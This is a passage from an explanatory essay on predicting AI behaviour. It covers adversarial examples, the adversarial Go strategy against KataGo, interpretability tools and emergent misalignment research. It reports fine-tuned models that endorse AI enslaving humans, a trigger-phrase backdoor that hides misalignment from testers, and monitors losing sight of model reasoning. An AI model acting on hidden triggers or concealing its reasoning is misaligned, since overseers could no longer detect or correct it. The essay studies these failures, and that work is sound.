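The second row shows how such a detector can work. It accepts an input only if a training example lies closer than the minimum gap, and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none can lie that close to a familiar one. At first it also flags many familiar inputs, but it flags fewer as examples fill the familiar region. Filling the region may take a very long time, because if it is ten gaps wide in each direction and each input consists of 20 numbers, there are 10²⁰ cells to cover in the worst case. Practical detectors often measure distance in a network's internal summary of an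 image instead of the raw pixels, because familiar and unfamiliar images tend to be further apart there.

Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a detector that works everywhere, although their theory supports detection when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both meaning and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties. A system that reads road signs may therefore easily flag a photograph of a cow, but a new type of speed sign in the usual colours and lettering is much harder to flag and more likely to cause an accident.

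### Adversarial examples as a long-running test

The unfamiliar inputs discussed so far arose by accident. Adversarial examples are designed to cause errors, so they test the worst case. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, and researchers have tried to eliminate them ever since, which provides an unusually long record for judging the view that unpredictability is an engineering problem.

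The best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. An attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network gets right no matter which permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can try all the changes, so *RobustBench* uses a fixed set of attack programs called AutoAttack. The resulting score is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower that limit.

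The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network practises on altered pictures. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss L small on each picture x with label y even after the worst permitted change δ:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An undefended network in the *RobustBench* table gets 94.78% of ordinary pictures right and 0% under attack. A defended network from 2019 got 59.53% right under attack, and the best one in October 2020 got 65.87%. The record rose to 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, and it hadn't changed in a copy of the table from May 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the 2024 network first. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) claimed 75.28% in *MeanSparse*, but the *RobustBench* table lists their network at 73.10%.

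That amounts to about eight points since October 2020 and none since 2024. The recent standstill is weak evidence of a limit, because researchers may have moved on to other problems. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended networks in this ranking and found none from after 2024.

Defended networks also do worse on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 30 of them with undefended networks of the same or similar design on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The defended networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. Both networks in the fog comparison had adversarial training, and an undefended network got 74.4% right in the same fog. Fog is an exception, since Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. Still, the fog result shows that protecting a network against one kind of change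 can make it worse at handling another.

### How far networks are from people

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, produced the record network and tried to estimate how much better any network could do. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a formula for the loss:

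loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time, even with unlimited training data. The record network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

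Bartoldson and colleagues then had three people classify the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their network. They were right about 64% of the time. Assuming people would also recognise every picture the network got right, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or changed it so that most viewers also put it in the wrong category. Without these, the network scored 79.49% and people 96.46%.

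Some of the apparent failure therefore comes from the test itself, since a network shouldn't call a picture a horse when it now looks like a deer. A gap of 17 points remains, but the human figure is rough because all three viewers belonged to the research team and the attack targeted the network, not them.

The predicted plateau also assumes that methods stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record holder's results with 20% less training computation, just by choosing a better balance between network size and data. They expect further progress to come more from better algorithms and designs than from scale.

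### Why the problem persists

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples come from useful features of the data rather than bugs in the network. They altered pictures slightly so that a network mistook them for another category, labelled each picture with that wrong category, and trained a new network only on these pictures. To a person, every label looked wrong. Yet the new network recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance. The faint patterns that fool networks must therefore carry real information about the categories, which people do not use. On this account, networks are fragile because training rewards them for using anything that predicts the label, so developers may be able to reduce the fragility by changing what they reward.

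Ali Shafahi and colleagues, also in 2019, proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable under certain geometric conditions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point lies close to the border of any large region. If a classifier assigns "cat" to half the surface of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, fewer than one in a million points on the surface are more than a tenth of the radius away from that half. The proof depends on the pictures in a category being spread widely through the space. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of it, so the theorem may not apply to them.

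Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke showed in 2021 that robustness can require a much larger network than fitting the training data does. A network needs about n parameters to fit n training examples. If each example consists of d numbers, it needs on the order of n × d parameters to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million parameters. The theorem assumes noisy labels and widely spread data, and it leaves constant factors open. It also gives only a minimum size and doesn't guarantee that a network that large will be robust. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with more than 300 million parameters, though on far more than 50,000 pictures, and those networks were still fragile. This limit is best understood as a size requirement that engineers can meet.

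Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected pictures that an undefended network assigned to a category with more than 90% confidence, including many that look like pure noise to a person. They estimated that these pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, while real photographs of one category varied in only about 10 to 20. If the pictures that a network classifies as "cat" extend in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is likely to have one nearby.

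Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had categories with fewer dimensions, but even the best networks' categories had far more dimensions than photographs do. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that reducing the dimensions would solve the problem. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also concludes, based on pictures generated with four defended networks, that resistance to attack does not guarantee that a network sorts pictures as people do.

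Human vision is the best reason to doubt that these failures reflect a fundamental limit on all learning systems. The small changes that fool networks seldom fool people, so at least one learning system can handle them. The comparison is a little unfair, because attackers can calculate a change from a network's weights but not from a brain. Still, none of the theorems covers every learning system on real photographs, and the experiments show only that current methods fall well short.

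### Losing at Go to a weak player

The board game Go avoids some of these complications because its rules are exact and a program can create unlimited training data by playing against itself. KataGo, a free program, plays much better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. It plays badly by ordinary standards, but it wins by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and KataGo fails to detect in time that the ring is in danger.

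Extra computation did not remove the weakness, since the opponent could still win when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. A Go expert on the research team then learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Based on ratings such as Elo, the original opponent would have had almost no chance, because those ratings are based on games against players with more ordinary styles.

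KataGo's developer added positions from such games to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the version of December 2023. The developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, and another retrained attacker won 56% against the version of May 2024 when it searched 65,536 steps per move. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the defence helped, and it may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the program still lost most of its games to a weak player, so the defence did not fix the problem.

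This weakness is avoidable in principle. Go has finitely many positions, so a perfect strategy exists, and a program that played perfectly would not have it. But the experiments show that a learning system can be excellent in the positions it usually encounters and very poor in positions that self-play almost never produces. KataGo's strong results against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness.

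### What broader data, scale and abstention have gained

Engineers have had more success with unfamiliar inputs that don't come from an attacker who has studied the network, and these are the majority. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, CLIP lost half as much accuracy as ResNet50 on road signs from left-out regions, probably partly because of its broader training.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They used visible changes such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, image corruptions and artistic renderings, and measured how often a change turned a right answer into a wrong one. Ten times as much training data lowered this rate by an average of 3.2 points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4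 points. Their fitted line for data is

failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

which gives about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. So an 18,000-fold increase in data removes only about a third of the failures. Even this may overstate the benefit of data, because the networks with more data also tended to be larger.

Careful data selection mattered as well as scale. The best network, a version of DINOv2, was trained on a carefully selected collection and failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures. Networks trained on about 155 times as much data came close to that result but did not match it. This supports the engineering view, since careful selection requires far fewer resources than a hundredfold increase in data.

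Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a network on pictures with geometric patterns. It then handled new arrangements of the patterns but not new colours. In a small comparison, six people were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while the performance of several networks fell sharply even at the easiest level with a pattern. Retraining KataGo had a similar result. Training on a known failure protects against similar failures, but the developers have to guess how far that protection extends.

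A network that can't classify an input correctly can still abstain, but how much this helps depends on what the system can do instead. A driverless car can slow down in unusual conditions, for example, whereas a Go program has to move. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar signs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 100 of the next 10,000 signs are unfamiliar, it catches 95 of them and misses five, but it also flags 495 familiar signs, so a person has to deal with 590 warnings, most of them false alarms. In a region where 1,000 of the 10,000 signs are unfamiliar, the same detector misses 50. The number of failures therefore depends on where the car is driven as well as on the detector, and the developer may not know in advance which region the car will enter.

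Abstention also requires a signal that something is wrong. The 2012 sign reader's errors mostly had low confidence scores, but the noise pictures that Salvatore and colleagues collected had scores above 90%. A confidence threshold can therefore work well for ordinary driving but give no protection against someone trying to defeat it.

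## Can a trained network be understood well enough to predict it?

Test results and confidence scores measure only a network's outputs, so they can miss weaknesses like KataGo's. Anyone who has the weights can also examine every step of the computation that produces those outputs, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to use this to predict failures without first finding the inputs that cause them. They have made a good deal of progress since 2023, but some philosophers argue that part of networks' opacity may be permanent because it comes from the way they learn.

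### An argument from the complexity of training

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) examines the training process instead of the finished network. Even the engineers who run it often can't explain why training went quickly or slowly, or why it produced one set of weights and not another. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

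One property is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a formula from population biology, x ← 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 becomes 0.530, while 0.52 becomes 0.996. In one network experiment they cite, changing a single setting of the distribution of random starting weights determined whether training succeeded. Another property is feedback. In the update rule for the road-sign network, the slope ∂L/∂w for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so every update changes the conditions for the next. Theorists have struggled to find a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop, so researchers mostly have to run the training to find out. Training is also sensitive to the data. In a 2017 experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, an imperceptible alteration to one training picture changed a network's answers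 on 16 of 30 test pictures.

Stein and Raidl conclude that these properties are fundamental to learning and that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", even for researchers with full access.

The argument shows that training is hard to predict, at least for the supervised networks it covers, but not that a trained network is beyond understanding. Physiologists worked out how the heart pumps blood long before anyone knew how an embryo forms one. Even for training, the conclusion may be too pessimistic. The example of training that failed from one kind of starting point comes from a 2015 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues that proposed a better kind, which engineers then widely adopted. Training is still sensitive to its starting point, but this causes much less trouble. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for coarser descriptions of training that leave out the individual weights,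 an approach that has worked for some computationally irreducible processes.

### Features in place of neurons

Most units in a trained network respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the network by studying one unit at a time. Researchers attribute this largely to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. This is possible if each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many units, rather than to a single unit.

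Suppose a layer has two units, so its activity is a point on a plane. It can represent three concepts as arrows of length 1, at angles of 120° to each other. To read off how strongly a concept is present, we multiply the activity by that concept's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, add the results and count a negative total as zero. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so both are still recognisable but weaker. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once. Layers with thousands of units have room for far more directions that barely overlap.

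A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover these directions. It turns the activity x of a layer into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

In the classic version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any one input. Each column of B gives the direction of one feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

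In October 2023, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, described a sparse autoencoder that extracted interpretable features from a single-layer language model. Less than two years later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

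However, the features leave out some of what the network uses to make its predictions. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it from features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Tracing a single answer

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how they lead to an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They first built a replacement model by substituting 30 million features for most of the original units. For a particular prompt, they then copied over two things that the features do not explain: the original model's attention pattern, which moves information between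 words, and error terms that make up the difference between the two models.

These let them calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their effects as arrows. They removed the weak arrows and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. It also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from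 a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

This method sometimes lets people predict a model's output. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, and suppressing "rabbit" produced a second line ending in "habit". Someone who could see those features could have guessed the rhyme a line ahead. Such features appeared in about half of the poems examined.

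They also found a mechanism involved in hallucination. Features meaning roughly "can't answer" are active by default when a person asks the model a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name, which suppressed the default, and it then incorrectly attributed a paper to that researcher. If the mechanism is common, hallucinations should cluster around people and things that a model has encountered often but has few facts about. That prediction would help a supervisor decide which answers to check.

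Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. They say that even in those, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They warn that failing to find a problem with this method would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. Each attribution graph explains how the model responds to one prompt, so anyone who wants to predict a failure must already have the prompt that causes it. A graph for one of KataGo's lost positions might have explained the loss, but only after an opponent had found the position.

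### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

A more recent method gives up the detailed wiring and reads only some of the contents. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. At each word, or piece of a word, the model holds a long list of numbers, h, which every layer updates. They measured how a small change in h at one layer affects the final layer, at that position and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

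J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying h by J, and then by the table the model uses to convert its final numbers into words, gives a ranking of words. The averaging removes the peculiarities of any one text, so the ranking shows what an internal state tends to make the model say in general. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such slopes, and they call the part of the activity it captures the J-space.

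In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the highest-ranked words in successive layers included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced its representation of that item with the representation of another item. The new item moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced only the part inside the J-space, and in 5% when they replaced only the part outside, which is more than 90% of the representation.

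But routine processing largely bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while the model read a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So a person who reads the J-space can follow some of the model's step-by-step reasoning but may miss its routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a given computation will pass through the J-space.

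This limits the lens's use for supervision. In a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick" at the start of replies that looked unremarkable. It needs little enough computation to run on large numbers of conversations. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough, because a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become as automatic as writing Spanish. The lens can also detect only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

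Anthropic commissioned the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For it, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He was persuaded that the model stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it. He also expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and thinks it will mainly help auditors form hypotheses. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite the Anthropic group's finding that a model's own account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it adds them. Developers also monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's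 written reasoning had become less informative to monitors.

### A surprise from 6,000 coding examples

All these examples start from behaviour that researchers had chosen to study. Emergent misalignment is a harder test because it surprised the field. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in February 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code that has a security hole but doesn't mention the hole.

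The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when asked questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or declared that AI should enslave humans. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions they had chosen in advance, the figure was about 6%.

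When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared, so the insecure code alone was not responsible. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published their result found it highly unexpected.

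In June 2025, Wang and colleagues published an explanation of the effect. They first reproduced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to imitate.

They then ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. To find out which of these caused misalignment, they added each feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o and measured whether its answers became misaligned. Of the ten features with the strongest effect, the top one represents what they call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their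 misalignment. For a model fine-tuned on insecure code, further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. By strengthening single features, they made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

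Together, these results suggest that a model trained on human writing learns representations of many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, so training on such code would strengthen the malicious character as well as the habit of writing insecure code. This would also explain why the effect almost vanishes when the insecure code is written for a class, since the writer is then being helpful.

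### Explanation after the fact, and forecasts before

The explanation came about four months after the surprise, although much of what it required was already available. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training, and the toxic persona direction already worked in the original model. Someone could have found that direction in 2024, but they could not have told from a catalogue of 2.1 million features that insecure code would activate it.

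Once researchers knew what to look for, the features did help with prediction. Wang and colleagues could tell aligned from misaligned models by the rise in the toxic persona feature, which sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary tests did. This gives an early warning, but only after training has begun.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict failures from the training data alone. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster estimated the probability that a given dataset would noticeably worsen a given failure in a given model. The test used datasets new to the forecaster and models more capable than any in its training.

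Leading AI models did badly when asked directly for a forecast. Chen and colleagues measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case that went wrong than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. A system that used an AI auditor and a simple statistical formula scored 0.80. The auditor reads the data and rates how coherently it pushes towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour in general. The formula combines these ratings with the usual frequency of the failure and the model's existing tendency towards it.

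The formula relies most heavily on the rating for bad behaviour in general, which Chen and colleagues included because of the persona findings. So those findings, which explained the original surprise only after it happened, have made similar surprises easier to foresee.

A score of 0.80 still leaves many errors. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the system was right 69.7% of the time. About 22% of the original test cases went wrong. If the system is equally accurate on good and bad cases, out of 100 such cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 bad ones and raise about 24 false alarms. A developer could use the system to decide which datasets to examine first, but could not rely on it to approve one. Chen and colleagues also note that multiple-choice answers are only a stand-in for behaviour in open conversation. When they used the system to remove suspect examples from a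 real dataset, the models did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in conversation was unclear.

Emergent misalignment may be less common than the first reports suggested, which would leave less to predict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before the misalignment appeared, so in most cases developers could avoid it by stopping training early and still keep over 90% of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule but found no strong runs that were better aligned and fit the training data equally well. The two results are compatible if stopping early works by giving up a little of the fit. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), reported rates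 depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

This history favours the view that unpredictability is an engineering problem, since researchers learned to explain, reverse and partly forecast a failure within about 18 months of its discovery. It is less reassuring about the next unexpected failure, because all of that work began with somebody noticing the problem.

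### How far can interpretability go?

Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people's failure to understand their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wanted the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan for AI models, and set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He presented this as a race because models might become extremely powerful before anyone could examine them properly. 2027 is only months away, and Anthropic's researchers are cautious about the J-space, which suggests that the goal is still some way off.

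Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in May 2025 in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, and that no explanation short enough for a person to follow could capture how they work in detail. In their view, years of research on neurons and circuits have produced little of practical value. They would rather work from the top down, with patterns of activity that are spread across a network and correspond to traits such as honesty.

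The persona research gives both sides some support. Ten features out of 2.1 million were enough to control the misalignment, so a specific question about a network can have a short answer even if the network as a whole has no short description. But the useful discovery was a single direction in one layer, and nobody had to trace the circuits that produce it. This approach is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, although the direction was found with a sparse autoencoder, one of the tools they doubt.

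Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, a much simpler method that fits one direction to labelled examples of the thing to be detected. The team made autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets aside the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now picks concrete safety problems, tries simple methods first and judges progress by measurable results. However, a probe requires somebody to know in advance what to look for, so it would have done little to help foresee emergent misalignment.

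Mathematical results also give reason to doubt that complete explanations are within reach. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi and colleagues studied the search for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces some behaviour by itself. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible parts, and they proved that many versions of the search are intractable in the worst case, as verification is. Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on every input, which is harder still to find because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a counterexample among all possible inputs.

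As with verification, trained networks may be much easier to understand than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues also found that a computer can quickly answer some more modest questions. For example, it can find a circuit that contains at least one part known to be indispensable, even when finding the smallest circuit is impractical.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting how a model will behave in new situations among the field's goals, but it also describes basic obstacles. Researchers do not know whether sparse autoencoders divide a network into the parts it uses, and they lack reliable ways to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right. Lindsey and colleagues similarly admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". These look more like the problems of a young science than signs of a permanent barrier, but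 nobody has shown that they can be solved.

Stein and Raidl are more pessimistic and suspect that research into reducing opacity "might be a pipe dream". They make an exception for algorithms designed to be interpretable from the start.

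## Can systems be built to be understandable or provable from the start?

For some jobs, a model that people can read works as well as an opaque one. For others, engineers can try to prove that a network always meets some requirement, or let a simpler component limit what the network can do. Each approach has had successes, mostly on problems much narrower than the ones people now give to language models.

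### Models simple enough to read

Developers often train an opaque model and then explain it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this practice. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even a close match can mislead, because the two models may use different information. In American crime data, for example, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an explanation based on race could imitate a model that never uses race.

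Rudin would rather use a readable model from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, which takes more than 130 factors into account. She compares it with a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

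On data from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both false alarms and missed arrests. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best possible list of rules is very hard in the worst case, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

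A judge can see at once what the list leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

However, COMPAS is a weak test of whether readable models can replace neural networks, because its opacity comes from secrecy rather than learning. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks that it would be readable if its owner published it. A readable model may also predict poorly. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Anyone can work out what the rule list will predict for a given person, but they still can't tell whether the police will arrest that person.

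A medical example is more relevant to learned models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one rule was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send patients with asthma home would have endangered them.

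The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. Its test score couldn't reveal the danger, because the pattern also held in the test data. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they worried about similar problems that nobody had noticed.

In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original network, published a readable alternative with colleagues. Its risk score is a sum of separate terms:

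score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The training program learns each f from the data, and doctors can inspect it as a graph. A few other terms each combine two factors. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods in the comparison. The asthma pattern appeared again, and developers could correct it by changing a single term. Readers can check the terms, though they need to know enough medicine to recognise a dangerous one.

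Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate applies mainly to data like these, where each column already means something. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. But she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, where the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing. She thinks developers can make image networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy, though such networks are much harder to read than a list of three rules.

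### Language models with most connections removed

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make language models easier to understand by removing most of their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other units, which discourages superposition.

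They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task when they fixed every other unit at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One circuit determines whether a quotation ends with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

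Another circuit, unlike an attribution graph, let the researchers work out in advance which prompts would make the model fail. A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets instead of one. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in a hundred give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket in ten gives. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave out a closing bracket when the list was very long, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

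Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

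A possible way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between them at each layer. When Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from a four-layer model. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

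### How to prove something about a network

Formal verification works even if nobody understands the network. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 2, and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

We want to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest check treats the units separately. Since h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at least 0, y is at most 2, which isn't good enough. But h₁ reaches 2 only when x is 2, and h₂ is then 1. A verifier can take this into account by splitting the problem into cases, in each of which the network is a linear formula:

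| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
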